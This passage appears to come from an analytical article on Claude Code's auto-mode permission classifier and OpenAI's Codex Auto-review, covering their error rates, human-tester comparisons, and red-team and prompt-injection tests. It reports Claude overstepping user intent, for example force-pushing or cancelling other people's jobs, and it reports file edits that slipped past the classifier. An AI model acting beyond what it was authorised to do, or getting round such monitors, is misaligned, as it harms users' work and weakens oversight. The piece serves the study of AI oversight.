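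The classifier received the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions. Claude Code removed Claude's explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to approve something it would otherwise block. It also removed the results of earlier commands, since an attacker might have planted instructions in a file or web page. When Anthropic tested other combinations, including the explanations and results made the classifier miss more dangerous actions. Leaving out the user's messages gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

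This protection also limits what the classifier can check. If a user writes "cancel my job" and Claude proposes to cancel job 123, the classifier can't look up whose job that is, and it doesn't receive the list from which Claude chose the number.

Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude tried to help but went beyond what the user wanted.

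| | False alarms on ordinary actions | Misses on overeager actions | Misses on artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Requiring both checks to agree can only reduce false alarms and increase misses. If F₁ and M₁ are the fast check's false-alarm and miss rates, and F₂ and M₂ are the slower check's rates on the actions it receives, the combined rates are

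false alarms = F₁ × F₂

misses = M₁ + (1 − M₁)M₂

Solving these for the slower check gives an F₂ of about 5% and an M₂ of about 11%, meaning that it cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that the fast check had flagged, but also about 11% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because constant interruptions would bring back the problem that auto mode was meant to solve. A false alarm usually does little harm, since Claude receives the reason for the block and tries another way.

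The 17% is imprecise because it represents about nine of only 52 actions, giving a 95% Wilson interval of about 9% to 30%. This interval accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee had rejected the action or someone had flagged it later, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing. It also used this test set to tune the fast check and compare designs, which may make the 17% too favourable.

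### A vague request treated as consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to shared code). Claude might then decide to force-push, which overwrites the shared history and can destroy other people's work, even though the user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the classifier treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later on.

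Under the classifier's instructions, anything Claude chose by itself was already unauthorised until the user agreed. They gave the example that "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but each version's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. Under the current guide too, asking Claude to clean up a repository doesn't permit a force-push, but asking it to force-push a particular branch does.

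A deny rule can't make this distinction either, because it doesn't depend on what the user asked for. It can block every force-push that matches its pattern, including those the user wants.

### Testers against the classifier

In August, Anthropic published a direct comparison between people and the classifier. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

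The testers stopped 143 of the commands and the classifier stopped 937. Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped six, so 137 were stopped by both.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The two safeguards disagreed on 806 commands, and the classifier was right on 800 of them. By McNemar's test, a split this uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance. The other six were negative flips, commands that the testers correctly stopped and the classifier let through. They make up 4% of the commands the testers had stopped. Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the number of commands correctly stopped from 937 to only 943.

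Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the study used. If testers saw the same few dozen commands repeatedly, the classifier's 1,053 verdicts weren't independent tests. The comparison also includes only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure false alarms, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, provides some indirect evidence about false alarms. About 10% of its sessions since mid-May had included at least one block, though some of those blocks were presumably correct.

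### How careful the human reviewer is

The classifier's advantage depends on how carefully the reviewers it replaces check commands. The testers worked on an artificial project with nothing of their own to lose, and they may have assumed the study's organisers wouldn't let them do damage. Programmers might look more carefully at commands that could delete their own work. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made the task easier.

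Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't fall. If the company placed the commands at random points, the testers' decline is good evidence of approval fatigue. But fatigue explains only part of the gap between the testers and the classifier, because even fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

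Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The August study is consistent with this because it measured what typical testers do, not what a careful reviewer can do. Someone who stops 95% of dangerous commands would still do better without the classifier. For example, some actions were in the March test because an employee had rejected them, and the classifier missed 17% of the whole set. In August, it missed 4% of the commands that testers stopped, but those commands were probably easier to recognise, and Anthropic had changed the classifier by then.

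In auto mode, ask rules still require the agent to request approval for any command they match, so a programmer can review changes to a live system and leave routine commands to the classifier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use by having a model review sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting records from a live database. It also rated how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

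These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the mode with the lower percentage could still have more seriously harmful sessions overall. For example, if people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode and the safety systems flagged 100 in manual mode and 300 in auto mode, the percentages would correspond to about six seriously harmful sessions in manual mode and seven in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

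The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Users had chosen their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been working on riskier systems. The result is consistent with the tester study, but it doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic hired outside companies to attack auto mode. One of them, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project. Apollo then tested the improved classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never received. It caught about half of the attacks that the original classifier had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the original had caught.

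If the old classifier missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new one would catch 60 of those but miss about 18 that the old one caught, for a total of about 78 misses. Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Adding a deny rule or a word to a list can't create new misses.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below 0.42%. If the ten repeats of a scenario always turn out the same way, there are only 72 independent tests and the limit is about 4%.

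The test also provides little evidence about the classifier itself, because attacks on recent Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with auto mode off. Most of the resistance must have come from the models. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) would like to believe the result, but wants more independent confirmation.

### An independent test on ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the weakness that Anthropic had described in March. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old files. The user's general aim was clear in each request, but its limits could be vague. For example, "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covers one job belonging to the user, but other people have jobs with similar names. A fixed answer key listed what Claude was allowed to change in each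 case.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something. A stronger Claude model compared each one with the answer key, and a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44.

| | Unauthorised actions | Allowed (misses) | Authorised actions | Blocked (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits, not reviewed | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
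| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The 81% has a 95% interval of 74% to 87%, far above Anthropic's 17%. Ji and colleagues say the two figures don't contradict each other because the tests contain different kinds of action. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the classifier had to identify exactly which ones the user meant. It often couldn't, because the command results that showed who owned a job are withheld from it by Claude Code.

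More than a third of the unauthorised actions also bypassed the classifier. When Claude couldn't find the usual command, it sometimes edited a project file that recorded the same information, though it wasn't trying to evade the check. Anthropic exempts such edits from the classifier because programmers can review them later, but later review is less reassuring when the file controls a running system.

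The classifier seemed to respond more to how drastic an action looked than to whether the user had authorised it. In tasks on shared or live systems, it missed 75% of unauthorised actions, compared with 88% elsewhere, but its false alarm rate was 35%, compared with 9% elsewhere. With auto mode on, Claude completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely, compared with 38 when it ran without any approval. Each task ran only once in each mode, so the four extra successes could be luck.

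Some of the answer key is debatable. A quarter of the requests used the wording "the stale jobs" instead of "my stale jobs", but the key still permitted changes only to the user's own jobs. The test also covered only one agent model and the classifier as it was in April. It had no human reviewers, so it can't show whether permission prompts would have worked better.

Auto mode's overall miss rate depends on how often requests are ambiguous in this way, so neither 17% nor 81% is the general rate. If a tenth of dangerous actions resembled those in the independent test and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, the rate would be 0.1 × 81% + 0.9 × 17% ≈ 23%. If the split were even, it would be 49%.

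### Judging a command without its effects

A classifier can also miss harm that the command's text doesn't reveal. The same clean-up command might delete only temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on the script it runs. The classifier can read the script among Claude's earlier actions if Claude wrote it during the session, but may have no record of its contents if it was already in the project.

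*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a harmful tool. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Under auto mode's rules, 62.7% of the harmful tasks ended in damage. Replacing auto mode's classifier with the paper's own system, Caper, reduced this to 6.9%. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records what changes. A language model then reads a short report of the effects and decides whether to keep them or restore the copy.

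Both versions used the same agent and the same model to judge commands, so the evidence about effects probably explains most of the difference. But neither model came from Anthropic, and the 62.7% doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it. The tasks were also designed to hide the harm, which makes them much harder than ordinary work.

Greater strictness wouldn't have solved the problem. In a separate comparison, Wu and colleagues gave Caper's judging model the full conversation but no report of effects, and it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of them, and damage fell from 17.6% to 7.8%.

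Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, so the researchers disabled the network. It observes a command only once, and a tool might behave differently the next time. Its report can also contain text from untrusted files, which Anthropic's design tries to keep away from the classifier. Anthropic has since added some evidence of its own. Before running a command that might discard unfinished work, Claude Code now checks whether there is any and reports the result to the classifier.

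### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. *Auto-review* describes an agent that works in a sandbox and must request approval before crossing its boundary, for instance to use the network. A separate reviewing agent can answer that request in place of the user. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same and the only change is who decides whether to allow an exception.

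A command that runs inside Codex's sandbox can't reach a forbidden folder or network address, and this guarantee doesn't depend on the reviewer. But the reviewer doesn't check commands that stay inside the sandbox, so it can't prevent damage there. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harmful actions in their tests would never have reached its reviewer. In Claude Code, the classifier reviews most shell commands, even those that affect only the project.

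OpenAI discusses its tests under the heading "Evaluating Systems With Few Deterministic Guarantees". It measured convenience on a sample of its employees' work from March 2026, but used partly artificial cases for safety because ordinary work contains too few dangerous actions. OpenAI stops the agent after repeated denials, to make it harder for the agent to keep trying until the reviewer approves an action.

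*When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide to configuring Codex, gives the results second-hand. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests it received and caught 90.3% of overeager actions. Of all actions, including those that needed no review, 99.93% went ahead. Denials were therefore 0.9% of requests and 0.07% of all actions, which implies that about one action in 13 reached the reviewer.

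The 90.3% isn't directly comparable with the 83% that Anthropic's classifier caught in March, because the two companies used different cases. Anthropic's test also had only 52 actions, which gives a 95% interval of about 70% to 91% for the share caught, so the two figures wouldn't establish a difference even if the cases had matched.
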